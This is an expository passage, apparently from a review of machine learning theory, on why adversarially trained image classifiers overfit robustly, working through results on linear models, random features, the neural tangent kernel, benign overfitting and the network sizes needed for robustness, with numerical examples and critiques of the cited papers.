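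For convex losses, Xiao and colleagues prove that the gap is at most of order (L²/n)·Σαₜ, as in ordinary training. The bound requires the SGD steps to bring w to within about 1/(pn) of its exact optimum each time. With p = 1 and 50,000 examples, that is about 0.00002, which nobody can check for a deep network. Xiao and colleagues extend the approach to non-convex losses that become convex when a large enough quadratic term is added. The robust loss has this property whenever the original loss is smooth in the weights.

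In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, the algorithm reduced robust overfitting, but a large robust gap remained, which they attribute to limited data. The result is consistent with non-smoothness as a cause of the decline. But the update makes u a running average of past weights, and they note that ordinary weight averaging plays a similar role. According to the stability bounds, averaging only halves the persistent term, while the new algorithm removes it. Comparing the new algorithm to weight averaging at equal training compute would therefore test the theory better than comparing it to plain SGD.

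## Linear, random-feature and very wide models

For some simple models, theorists can calculate the robust test error instead of only bounding it. Most of these calculations let the number of training examples n and the number of input coordinates d grow in a fixed ratio, because quantities that depend on the random data then converge to fixed values. In some models, interpolation (fitting the training set exactly) harms robustness even when the data contain no noise, but in others a classifier can fit wrong labels and still be almost as robust as possible on new inputs.

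### Ridge regression on noiseless data

In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied linear regression under ℓ2 attack and linear classification under ℓ∞ attack. In the regression problem, inputs have independent standard Gaussian coordinates and the target is y = ⟨θ*, x⟩ for an unknown vector θ* of length 1. Ridge regression minimizes the average squared error plus λ‖θ‖₂². When d exceeds n and λ tends to zero, its solution approaches the shortest vector that fits every example.

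Training involves no attack. At test time, the attacker may move the input by a distance of up to ε, but only at right angles to θ*, so that the true value stays the same. Let A be the squared error of the fitted vector along θ*, and B the squared length of its component at right angles to θ*. The clean risk is A + B. The attacker can shift any prediction by ε√B, which gives a robust risk of

A + B + 1.6·ε·√(B(A + B)) + ε²B,

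where 1.6 stands for 2√(2/π). The attack therefore makes B more costly than A. A ridge penalty shortens the fitted vector, which raises A and lowers B. For d/n = 4 and ε = 0.4, the formulas give:

| Estimator | A | B | Clean risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolating (λ → 0) | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Ridge, λ = 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
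| Always predict zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The interpolating solution has the lowest clean risk in the table, but under attack it does worse than a predictor that ignores the input. The best λ grows with d/n. In simulations with 1,000 examples, the measured risks closely matched the theory.

Donhauser and colleagues use ridge regression as a proxy for early stopping, but a short argument applies directly to gradient descent. Gradient descent started from zero stays in the span of the training inputs and approaches the interpolating vector, which is the point of that span closest to θ*. Near the end of training, stopping slightly earlier therefore changes the clean risk only to second order but lowers B to first order. With small steps, the robust test risk must then rise at the end of training while the clean test risk is still falling. CIFAR-10 networks show the same combination under adversarial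 training, whereas in this regression setting it arises under ordinary training. Adversarial training with the usual ℓ2 attack prevents a regression model from interpolating and has an effect similar to a ridge penalty.

### Logistic regression under an ℓ∞ attack

A classifier only has to get the sign of its output right, so it can fit perturbed training examples. Donhauser and colleagues analysed adversarially trained logistic regression with a ridge penalty. In their setup, the label is the sign of the input's first coordinate, and the other d − 1 coordinates don't affect it. At ε = 0.1, an ordinary ℓ∞ attack pushes about 8 percent of the inputs across the true boundary, which amounts to label noise. They therefore also studied attacks that leave the first coordinate unchanged, and found similar results.

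In their simulations with 1,000 examples and 8,000 coordinates, robust test error rose substantially as they weakened the penalty well beyond the point where robust training accuracy reached 100 percent. Training for too long without a penalty had the same effect. They explain this using the robust margin y⟨θ, x⟩ − ε‖θ‖₁ of a linear classifier.

A strong penalty keeps the weights small, and the logistic loss is then almost linear. Training in effect maximizes the average robust margin, ⟨u, θ⟩ − ε‖θ‖₁, where u is the average of y·x over the training set. For a fixed length of θ, the best θ is proportional to u after each entry has been moved towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. The first entry of u is about 0.8. The others are noise with a standard deviation of 0.032, and only about a dozen of the 7,999 exceed 0.1 in absolute value, so adversarial training sets nearly all the irrelevant weights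 to zero.

A weak penalty leads to the classifier with the largest minimum margin. Some training examples have a first coordinate close to zero, so the true classifier gets them right by only a small margin. To raise their margins, training has to use their other coordinates, which spreads weight over thousands of irrelevant entries and increases ‖θ‖₁. The ratio of ‖θ‖₁ to ‖θ‖₂ closely tracked robust error in the simulations. Flipping some of the training labels lowered the robust error of the unpenalized classifier, because it could no longer fit every example, but a well-chosen penalty gave an even lower robust error.

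The theorem gives the limiting clean and robust errors in terms of a small optimization problem. Donhauser and colleagues solved this problem numerically, so the advantage of the penalty is shown by computed curves but not proved for all parameters. They left a proof for early stopping to future work. The theorem also assumes that ε shrinks like 1/√d. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification (2025)* explains why such scaling is needed. An attack that grows too slowly with dimension has no effect in the limit, and one that grows too fast flips every label. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training (2024)* reduces the robust error of adversarially trained linear models to three statistics of the solution, which can be computed without solving the full problem.

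### Random features and the effect of width

A linear model has d weights, so its size can't change unless d changes too. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, removed this restriction with a random-features model, a two-layer network with N hidden ReLU neurons. Its first-layer weights stay at random values, and only the second layer is trained. The targets are a linear function of Gaussian inputs plus noise of variance τ². The loss is the squared error, the attack is an ℓ2 perturbation of radius ε, and training finds the exact RERM. N, n and d grow in proportion.

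The proof gets around the lack of a formula for the worst perturbation in four steps.

1. A perturbation of bounded length rarely switches a neuron on or off in high dimensions, so the network is almost linear around each input. The attack then adds ε times the length of the gradient to the absolute error.
2. This length is nearly the same for almost all training examples, so one penalty that depends only on the weights can replace the separate attacks.
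3. Gaussian features with matching correlations can replace the random ReLU features without changing the limit.
4. A comparison theorem for Gaussian processes reduces the remaining problem to an optimization over five numbers.

The resulting robust risk is V + 1.6·s·√V + s², where V is the clean risk and s is the shift that the attacker can cause. It has the same form as in ridge regression. Gradient descent with d = 100 and n = 300 closely matched this prediction.

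Without an attack, the test error peaks where N equals n and then falls, reaching its lowest value at infinite width. Under attack, with three examples per coordinate, no noise and ε up to 0.5, robust risk is instead lowest at a finite width above n and rises beyond it. Hassani and Javanmard also show robust risk increasing with width over the whole range for ε = 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 examples per coordinate. For ε of 1 or more, the risk rises to a peak and then falls, but it never gets below the risk of always predicting zero.

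In the large-radius result, the attack leaves hardly anything to learn. At ε = 1, the attacker can change the true function by as much as its standard deviation. With τ² = 0.5, even the best multiple of the true function has a robust risk of about 1.5, the same as predicting zero. The trained model still does worse than this on new data. Its robust training loss can be no higher than the zero predictor's, because the zero predictor is in the model's class, so the gap between training and test loss is due to overfitting.

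The prediction about width does not match the learning curves on CIFAR-10, where doubling the width of a Wide ResNet lowered both the best and the final robust error. Extra width may help a Wide ResNet learn its features, whereas the features in a random-feature model are fixed. The calculation also describes only the final minimizer, so it concerns the gap and not the decline.

### Learning curves without a training set

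Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, calculates the whole course of adversarial training for models that depend on the input through a single linear combination. Inputs come from one or two Gaussian classes, and each SGD step uses a fresh example. As d grows, the robust test risk follows a deterministic curve described by a system of differential equations.

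For the squared loss, the formula for robust risk shows how the attack affects training. With s = ε‖θ‖₂, half its gradient contains the term

(ε² + 0.8·ε·√V/‖θ‖₂)·θ,

which acts like a ridge penalty of changing strength. For ε = 0.1 and ‖θ‖₂ = 1, the coefficient falls from 0.09 at √V = 1 to 0.018 at √V = 0.1. The attack also changes the effective learning rate. Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the most robust solution, even without noise, whereas some constant rates do so for ordinary least squares.

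This cannot be overfitting, because no example occurs twice. Adversarial training can evidently move away from a robust solution just because its steps are too large. Large steps are unlikely to explain the CIFAR-10 curves, though, since robust test error there starts to rise after a cut in the learning rate.

### The neural tangent kernel

For networks with many trained layers, an exact calculation is possible when the layers are extremely wide. Consider a network f trained on the squared loss. A small gradient step on a training example (x′, y′) changes the output at another input x in proportion to

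−K(x, x′)·(f(x′) − y′),

where K(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to the weights. K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how strongly learning about one input affects the output at another. In an ordinary network K changes during training as the network learns features. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that in the limit of infinite width it is a fixed function, which depends on the architecture but not on the random initial weights.

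Training then becomes a linear problem. Let r be the vector of residuals f(xᵢ) − yᵢ on the training set, and let K also denote the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Under continuous gradient descent, r changes at the rate −Kr, so r(t) = e^(−Kt)·r(0). The outputs on the training inputs determine the output everywhere else, so training can reach only one interpolating solution from a given starting point.

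Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, extended this to adversarial training of fully connected networks of any depth. Their loss is also the squared error, but their attack is neither an ℓ∞ nor an ℓ2 perturbation of fixed radius. The limits of a box or ball are awkward for continuous-time calculations, so they let the attacker follow the gradient of the loss for a fixed time, at a rate ηᵢ(t) that sets the strength of the attack on example i. In the wide limit, the gradient of the network with respect to its input stays close to its initial value. The attack then multiplies the residual of example i by a factor

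eᵢ = exp(ηᵢ(t)·S·‖∇ₓf₀(xᵢ)‖²),

where S is the duration of the attack and f₀ the initial network. With E for the diagonal matrix of these factors, the residuals now change at the rate −KEr.

Fu and Wang solve this equation as r(t) = e^(−KΞ(t))·r(0), where Ξ(t) contains each example's factor added up over time. The formula is exact if the ratios between the factors stay constant. Otherwise, their proof incorrectly merges exponentials of matrices that do not commute. Their main conclusion still holds, because it can be proved without the formula. If K is positive definite, rᵀK⁻¹r falls at the rate 2rᵀEr, which is at least 2‖r‖² because every factor is at least 1. The residuals therefore shrink to zero, and the network reaches the same solution as ordinary training from the same start. Fu and Wang call this degeneration and regard it as the main cause of robust overfitting. They suggest that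 very strong attacks may prevent it, but the same calculation rules this out in their model.

An example with two training points shows the effect. Their labels are 1 and −1, K is 1 for each point with itself and 0.5 between the two, and the network's outputs start at zero. A test input halfway between the points has a kernel value of 0.75 with each. Under ordinary training, the network's output at the test input stays at 0. If the attack multiplies the residual of the second point by 4 and leaves the first unchanged, the network fits the second point sooner. The output at the test input is then −0.37 at time 0.5 and −0.02 at time 5, and it tends to 0 as time goes to infinity.

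### How much degeneration explains

In this model, adversarial training differs from ordinary training only in how fast it fits each example. If the factors are equal for all examples, it follows the same path as ordinary training, but faster. For an infinitely wide fully connected network, ‖∇ₓf₀(x)‖ depends only on the length of x, so the factors are equal when the inputs have equal length and the attacks are equally strong. Any robustness that adversarial training adds must therefore come from differences between the factors or from stopping early.

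The attack also disappears once the network fits the clean example, because the gradient of the squared loss is zero there. An attacker who can search the whole box would usually still find points where the output differs from yᵢ. Degeneration therefore depends heavily on the substitute attack.

Its prediction for the end of training does not fit the experiments either. Adversarially trained networks lose some robustness on new images, but they do not turn into ordinarily trained networks. Fu and Wang used ordinary training on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images to obtain infinitely wide networks, whose robust test accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 was between 1 and 10 percent, depending on depth and architecture. The adversarially trained Wide ResNet of Rice and colleagues still had nearly 49 percent at the end of training.

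The theorem compares outputs rather than robust test errors, so it shows where training ends but not that the network was more robust earlier in training. The approximation by a linear model also holds over a fixed training time as the width grows, and it requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

Fu and Wang tested the role of Ξ by choosing its diagonal entries directly. Their method, Adv-NTK, used 10,000 images to build the infinitely wide network and tuned the entries against ℓ∞ PGD attacks on 2,000 others. At radius 8/255, this raised the robust accuracy of a five-layer fully connected network from 4.7 to 21.9 percent, compared with 21.1 percent for adversarial training of a finite network. Several of the deeper finite networks failed to train and stayed at the chance level of 10 percent. The tuned networks did not beat the best checkpoint of adversarial training. The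 experiment shows that fitting the training set unevenly and incompletely can make a kernel model more robust, but Fu and Wang tuned the entries on held-out images rather than deriving them from the dynamics of adversarial training.

### Can networks in the kernel regime be robust?

The NTK describes networks whose weights barely move from their random starting values, which theorists call lazy training. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that such networks can be highly vulnerable however they are trained, even adversarially. They consider two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden neurons, in which each neuron's weight vector stays within a constant times 1/√m of its initial value. For any data distribution on the unit sphere, with high probability over the initial weights, all of these networks have a robust error of at least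 90 percent under ℓ2 perturbations of radius about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof shows that at a typical input, the network's output is of constant size, but its gradient with respect to the input has length of order √d. The gradient changes little nearby, so one step of length about 1/√d along the gradient, in the direction that moves the output toward zero, flips the output's sign. For a CIFAR-10 image of Euclidean length 28, the corresponding step is about 0.5 times a constant, while an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can move the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74.

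If every network in this regime has high robust error, early stopping has no robustness to preserve, and the NTK cannot explain how networks first gain robustness and then lose it. This objection is serious, but the theorem applies only when the width is between orders d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), which excludes infinite width. If the constants in both bounds are 1, no width satisfies this condition until d reaches about three million.

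The steep slope also comes almost entirely from the random initial network. Lazy training changes the output and the slope by at most a constant. The proof no longer applies if one cancels the initial output, for example by subtracting two copies of the network with the same starting weights. Fu and Wang's formula for infinite width also removes the random part, because it averages over initial weights.

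Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, analyse a deep ReLU network with such a cancelling start. They study regression with noisy targets, ordinary training and ℓ2 attacks of radius ρ, for a fixed d. With early stopping, the robust risk is of order

ρ^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)),

where s measures the smoothness of the true function, and no estimator has a better rate. If training continues until it fits the noise, the robust risk diverges. Hou and colleagues also determine when in training this happens, so here a proof does compare two moments of one run. They show that an estimator can interpolate noisy data, have vanishing clean error and still have infinite robust risk, using a kernel with narrow spikes around the training inputs. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression (2026)* extends the point to interpolation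 in general: no estimator that fits noisy data exactly attains the best rate under attack.

These results make early stopping in the kernel regime more credible, but they concern ordinary training on noisy targets. The kernel regime also leaves out feature learning. Wang and colleagues found that robust accuracy increased as they let the weights move further from their starting values, which suggests that much of real networks' robustness comes from outside this regime.

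### When fitting noise does little harm

Theorists call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still performs almost optimally on new data. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness (2024)* shows that such a model can still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In linear regression whose input covariance makes the clean risk vanish, the minimum-norm interpolator still has a large robust risk because fitting the noise gives it a large norm. Without noise, the interpolator is robust in that setting. Donhauser and colleagues found that overfitting harms robustness even without noise, because in their setting the inputs vary equally in all directions and there are too few examples to recover the true parameter vector θ*.

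Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that overfitting can also be benign under attack. Their data form two classes centred on μ and −μ, with independent noise in every coordinate, and a small share η of the labels may be wrong. They train a linear classifier by adversarial gradient descent on the exponential loss until it fits all n examples. They assume that the number of coordinates d is at least of order n² log n and n‖μ‖₂². If ‖μ‖₂ grows like d^r for some r between 1/4 and 1/2 and the perturbation radius is small enough, robust test error approaches η, which is about the lowest possible value.

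High dimension makes this possible because the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles. The classifier can fit a wrong label by using that example's own noise, with little effect on its predictions for other inputs. The proof shows that all examples keep comparable losses during training, so the mislabelled ones never dominate it.

The theorem covers ℓp attacks for every finite p but not ℓ∞, because its step-size condition breaks down at p = ∞. For p above 2, the bound contains an extra term that approaches ε√d as p grows. Chen and colleagues tested ℓ∞ attacks with 50 training examples, ε = 0.01 and 10 percent wrong labels. When ‖μ‖₂ was d^0.3 or d^0.4, robust error fell towards 10 percent as d grew. When ‖μ‖₂ was d^0.2, it first fell and then rose, although training error was still zero.

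Whether fitting is benign depends on the radius, the norm and the shape of the signal together. For example, suppose the data have a million coordinates, unit noise, ‖μ‖₂ = 63 and 50 training examples, five of them mislabelled. A simpler classifier, whose weight vector is the sum of y·x over the training set, fits all 50 examples, as the adversarially trained classifier does. The table gives the radius at which an attack reduces the average margin to zero. The ideal classifier has weights μ.

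| Attack and signal | Ideal classifier, new inputs | Fitted classifier, new inputs | Fitted classifier, mislabelled training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, any signal of this length | 63 | 21 | 112 |
| ℓ∞, signal spread over all coordinates | 0.063 | 0.027 | 0.14 |
| ℓ∞, signal in one coordinate | 63 | 0.028 | 0.15 |

At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, the fitted classifier is robust on new inputs despite the five wrong labels. At 0.04 it still withstands every attack on its training set, but its robust test error is close to 100 percent, even though the ideal classifier makes almost no errors. The loss of robustness is greatest when the signal lies in one coordinate, because the ℓ∞ attacker exploits the many small weights that come from memorized noise. Donhauser and colleagues assumed such a signal. Adversarial training would push small weights towards zero, so it could tolerate somewhat larger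 radii than this simple sum.

The proof of benign overfitting needs far more coordinates than images have. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images, so n² alone is 2.5 billion, while each image has 3,072 coordinates.

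## How large a network must be to be robust

Robust test error could also be high because the network is so small that no setting of its weights gives a robust classifier. The representation complexity of a property is the number of parameters a network needs to represent a function with that property. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that fitting a training set robustly takes a moderate number of parameters, while low robust test error can require a number exponential in the input dimension d.

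### Fitting the training set robustly

If inputs are not perturbed, a ReLU network can fit any n distinct training inputs with about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, plus d weights for the d-dimensional input. Robust fitting requires the correct label throughout a box of radius ε around each training input. Let s be the smallest ℓ∞ distance between inputs with different labels, which is 0.212 for CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues show that for ε below s/4, a network with about n·d parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can achieve zero robust training error.

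Under an ℓ∞ attack, such a network can consist of one detector for each positive training example xᵢ.

1. Compute the distance t = ‖x − xᵢ‖∞. ReLU units do this exactly, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) and max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Comparing the coordinates in pairs takes on the order of d parameters.
2. Turn t into a detector value, (ReLU(R − t) − ReLU(ε − t))/(R − ε). This is 1 for t up to ε, 0 from R onwards, and linear in between.
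3. Add up all the detector values and subtract 1/2.

Points in the box of a negative example are at least s − ε away from every positive example. If R is between ε and s − ε, the sum is therefore negative on the boxes of negative examples and positive on the boxes of positive examples. This version works for every ε below s/2.

Li and colleagues also prove that some datasets require on the order of √(n·d) parameters. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) improves this lower bound by considering the first layer. For some datasets, that layer needs at least ρ²·min(n − 1, d) neurons, where ρ = 2ε/s and the boxes of opposite classes can touch at ρ = 1.

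A small example shows why. Label the origin − and the d unit vectors +, so that s = 1. A first layer with m neurons depends only on the projection of the input onto a subspace of at most m dimensions. The squared lengths of the projected unit vectors add up to at most m, so at least one has length at most √(m/d). If √(m/d) < ρ, the attacker can move this unit vector and the origin towards each other, each by less than ρ/2, until the first layer gives the same output for both. Robust fitting therefore requires m ≥ ρ²d.

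At the CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, ρ is about 0.30, so the bound is 270 neurons, or about 830,000 weights in a fully connected first layer. A convolutional layer can have that many neurons with far fewer parameters because it reuses its weights across the image. For ℓ2 attacks, Kim and colleagues show that robustness requires no extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors, if ρ is at most 1/(5n√d), which is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ for CIFAR-10.

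The shape of the network matters too. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) shows that width d + 4 and depth of order n·d are enough under ℓ∞ attack, for any radius at which the separation between data points guarantees that the boxes around them are disjoint. Narrower networks can also fit robustly if the radius is small, but at a fixed width below d, the radius that works for every dataset shrinks towards zero as n grows. The smallest networks for ordinary fitting have constant width, so they cannot be robust at a fixed radius.

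### A grid of coin tosses

Low robust test error requires a network to classify correctly around every input that can occur, not just around the n training inputs. When the classes are at least s apart, a robust classifier exists for every ε below s/2. Li and colleagues approximate one with a ReLU network of exponential size and prove that exponential size can be unavoidable, even on data that a single linear neuron classifies perfectly.

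Let K be the largest whole number not above 1/s. The inputs form a grid with K positions along each of the first d − 1 coordinates, so there are K^(d−1) of them. A coin toss for each input decides whether its last coordinate is slightly above or slightly below 1/2, and the label is the result of the toss. Any two inputs are at least s apart, and the sign of x_d − 1/2 always gives the correct label.

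An attacker can move every input to x_d = 1/2, where the last coordinate no longer carries any information. A robust classifier must therefore reproduce the coin toss at every point of this flattened grid. If networks of a given size can do this for every outcome of the tosses, their VC dimension is at least K^(d−1). The VC dimension of ReLU networks with a fixed architecture and M parameters is at most of order M², up to logarithmic factors.

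Even if the classifier may get 10 percent of the grid points wrong, the required VC dimension is still proportional to the number of grid points, m = K^(d−1). Any given label pattern has about 2^(0.47m) patterns that differ from it on at most 10 percent of the points. The networks must therefore produce at least 2^(0.53m) patterns to come within 10 percent of all 2^m possible labelings, which requires a VC dimension of about 0.12m.

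Li and colleagues cover all architectures with up to M parameters at once by embedding them in one network with M³ parameters, so their final bound is of order K^((d−1)/6). For CIFAR-10's separation, K is 4 and the bound is about 10^308.

### A classifier that memorizes boxes

The CIFAR-10 networks have low clean test error as well as high robust test error, so a theory needs to account for both. Li and Li show that a moderately larger network can combine low clean test error, low robust training error and high robust test error, which they call "clean generalization and robust overfitting" (CGRO). They assume that inputs are bounded, that the classes lie more than 2ε apart, and that some network f_clean, whose size is polynomial in d, has low clean error but high robust error.

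Let Bᵢ be the box of radius ε around training input xᵢ, and let 1[·] equal 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The classifier is

f(x) = f_clean(x)·(1 − 1[x ∈ B₁ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ]) + Σᵢ yᵢ·1[x ∈ Bᵢ].

Inside a box it returns the stored label, and everywhere else it returns the output of f_clean.

Class separation prevents conflicts between stored labels. If a point lies in two boxes, their centres are at most 2ε apart and so have the same label. Li and Li state that no two boxes overlap, but separation guarantees this only for boxes of opposite classes. Overlap within a class is harmless because the sum keeps its sign. Separation also protects clean test accuracy. A new positive input is more than 2ε from every negative training input, so it never falls in a box with the wrong label.

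Robust training error is therefore zero, and clean test error is no higher than that of f_clean. An attacker can move a new input x to a nearby point z that f_clean misclassifies. If z is outside all the boxes, f also misclassifies it. When f_clean is the sign of x_d − 1/2 on the grid, every input missing from the training set is vulnerable. With 50,000 training examples and about 10^1849 grid points, robust test error is practically 100 percent.

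This last step needs a condition that Li and Li do not state. If only two inputs can occur and both are in the training set, a classifier with zero robust training error also has zero robust test error, so no CGRO classifier exists. The step holds if most new inputs lie more than 2ε from every training input, as is typical of spread-out data in high dimensions.

To build the classifier from ReLU units, Li and Li rewrite it as

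f(x) = f_clean(x) + Σᵢ (yᵢ − f_clean(x))·1[x ∈ Bᵢ].

Where k boxes of one class overlap, this formula gives k·y − (k − 1)·f_clean(x), which has the right sign if f_clean stays between −1 and 1. Computing each term requires a distance, a two-neuron ramp in place of the sharp indicator, and one multiplication, which a small network can approximate. Li and Li write out the proof for ℓ2 distances, which can be replaced by the exact formula for ℓ∞ distance above. Memorization adds on the order of n·d parameters to those of f_clean.

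Their second theorem shows that, for some distribution satisfying the same assumptions, every network of less than exponential size has robust test error above some constant. They prove it by finding a flat piece of f_clean's decision boundary and placing the inputs on either side of it. The coin-toss grid meets all three assumptions, so the theorem also follows directly from the 2022 result.

For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, ignoring logarithmic factors and unknown constants, the counts are:

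| Goal | Parameters | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the labels without an attacker | √n + d | 3,300 |
| Fit robustly, required for some datasets (Li and colleagues) | √(n·d) | 12,400 |
| Fit robustly, enough for every separated dataset | n·d | 154 million |
| Fit robustly with low clean test error | n·d plus f_clean | 154 million plus f_clean |
| Low robust test error on the worst distribution | at least 4^((d−1)/6) | 10^308 |

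The constants are large enough to matter. Shi and colleagues use an explicit box detector with four neurons for each of the 3,072 input coordinates, or 12,288 per image. Covering all of CIFAR-10 this way takes 614 million neurons and about 1.8 billion non-zero weights. A Wide ResNet reaches more than 99 percent robust training accuracy with tens of millions of weights, so it must fit the images more efficiently than by storing each box separately.

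### Is size the reason on real images?

In the grid example, a larger network would not help. The 50,000 training examples give no information about the coin tosses at other grid points, so any learner has an expected robust error of at least 50 percent on those points. The shortage of data in this example is therefore as severe as the shortage of parameters.

Natural images are not labelled at random, and Li and colleagues caution that real data may have structure that makes robust classification easier. They study one such structure, in which all inputs lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface inside the d-dimensional space. If the attacker must also stay on this surface, a network whose size is exponential in k·log d is enough. For surfaces with non-negative curvature, there is still a lower bound on network size that is exponential in k.

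These bounds barely constrain the size of the smallest robust network for CIFAR-10 images on such a surface. The lower bound is of order (s√(d/k))^(−k/2), which is below 1 unless k is more than about 138. For k = 10, the upper bound is about 10^230 if the hidden constants are 1.

Li and Li suggest that training may end in the CGRO regime because a robust classifier is much more complex than a CGRO one. But their upper bound applies to any distribution that meets the assumptions, including those on which a small network can be robust. Suppose the first pixel is above 0.7 for positive images and below 0.3 for negative ones, while the second is 0.51 and 0.49 respectively. A single neuron that reads the second pixel can serve as f_clean, and memorizing the boxes then takes on the order of n·d parameters. A single neuron that reads the first pixel is robust at ε = 0.1, so the robust classifier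 is far smaller than the CGRO one.

Even where the memorizing network is smaller, training need not find it, because gradient descent does not minimize the number of parameters. Li and Li do prove that training leads to memorization, but in a separate theorem that covers only two-layer networks on structured data. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) makes a related argument that networks fit simple features first and neglect robust features that are harder to fit. That argument is about networks that minimize the ordinary training loss, whereas adversarial training penalizes reliance on fragile features.

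Li and Li also looked for signs of the construction in trained networks. They adversarially trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a residual network on CIFAR-10, then measured how steeply the loss could change within various distances of the training images. The loss was flat up to the training radius and very steep beyond it. On CIFAR-10, the loss near test images became steeper as training continued. A network that memorizes boxes should show these patterns, but flatness around the training images is weak evidence of memorization, since adversarial training directly rewards it and a network that is robust everywhere would have it too. The steepening around test images is more informative, but it is closer to another measure of the robust generalization gap than to an explanation of it.

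Network size alone also cannot explain why robust test error rises during training, because the network has the same number of parameters at the best checkpoint and the last. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, doubling the width lowered robust test error only slightly.

### The same boxes with a robust classifier outside

Shi and colleagues prove an opposing result for ℓ∞ attacks with almost the same construction. Their network also stores the training labels inside boxes, but outside the boxes it uses a smooth approximation of the true label probabilities instead of a fragile f_clean. Both networks fit the training set perfectly under attack and differ only away from the training examples.

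The classification theorem requires four conditions:

- The two classes are at least 2ε apart, and the attacker can only move an input to another possible input.
- The density of the inputs is within constant factors of uniform.
- The probability of a positive label has α bounded derivatives as a function of the input and always differs from 1/2 by more than ζ.
- ε is less than q/3, where q is half the smallest distance between any two training inputs.

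Under these conditions, infinitely many networks reach zero adversarial training loss (the theorem uses the hinge loss), with an expected robust error that exceeds the lowest possible by at most

3J·((4 + 2C)ε)^d·n.

J is the highest density relative to the uniform distribution. C sets how quickly each box detector falls to zero and can be any constant between 0 and 1. The networks have on the order of ζ^(−d/α)·log(1/ζ) + n non-zero parameters, with d treated as a constant in the second term.

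The bound on the error comes from the volume of the regions around the training inputs. Memorized noise can cause a robust error only if the test input lies within about 2ε of a training input, that is, in a box of side 4ε centered on it. At ε = 8/255 and the dimensions of CIFAR-10, n such boxes have a total volume of about 10^(−2764), so memorization does almost no harm if J is moderate. However, if photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, J is enormous, and if they lie on a lower-dimensional surface, J is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

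Shi and colleagues conclude from a matching lower bound that a robust generalization gap is inevitable. That bound is proportional to the label noise and to the same volume, so it is zero when the labels have no noise. Unless the density factor is huge, the bound cannot account for the gap of 38 percentage points between robust and clean test error on CIFAR-10.

The radius condition is stricter than Shi and colleagues suggest. They point out that q can be at most n^(−1/d), which is nearly 1 for CIFAR-10, but q could be much smaller than this limit. The measured distance of 0.212 between classes implies that q is at most 0.106, so ε must be below 0.035. The usual radius of 0.031 is just small enough to meet the condition, provided no two training images of the same class are closer than 0.188.

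The smoothness condition largely determines the size of the network. With ζ = 0.1 and ten bounded derivatives, ζ^(−d/α) is about 10^307. Reducing it to 100 million requires 384 bounded derivatives. The hidden constant also depends on how large the derivatives are. If the label probability follows a wave, with the more likely label switching every h units, its α-th derivative is of order ζ(π/h)^α. With this factor included, the size is about (π/h)^d, which is exponential in d however large α is. The number of parameters is therefore moderate only if labels change slowly across the input space, unlike those on the coin-toss grid.

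The construction also uses the true label probabilities, which no learning algorithm has access to, so it proves only that good solutions exist. For regression, Shi and colleagues build a network from the training data alone, with on the order of n·log n parameters and a near-optimal clean error of order n^(−2α/(2α + d)). For CIFAR-10's sample size and input dimension, with α = 10, this rate is 0.93, so the guarantee is weak even without an attacker.

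The two results also allow different attacks. On the coin-toss grid, the attack moves inputs to x_d = 1/2, where no real input lies. The theorem by Shi and colleagues restricts the attacker to possible inputs. Under that restriction, no attack on the grid could succeed, so the single linear neuron would already be robust. Attacks on image classifiers are not restricted in this way, since PGD may use any point in the box, whether or not it resembles a photograph.

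## How structured data makes feature learning analysable

The path that gradient descent takes determines whether adversarial training produces a robust network or a fragile one. Nobody can follow that path mathematically for photographs, because the change in each weight depends on all the other weights. Theorists so far have instead invented data in which only a few directions matter, and tracked how strongly the weights point along each of them. They used this method to give the first explanations of why ordinary training produces fragile networks and how adversarial training changes what networks learn. The proofs that adversarial training can overfit also use this method.

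### Three kinds of artificial data

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) uses sparse coding, a long-established model of images and sound. An input is x = Mz + ξ, where the columns of M are d perpendicular unit vectors (the features), z gives the amount of each feature, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d entries of z are non-zero, and each of these is at least 1/√k in size. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, where the weights are similar in size. For d = 10,000 and k = d^0.36, an input contains about 28 features, each with a strength of at least 0.19.

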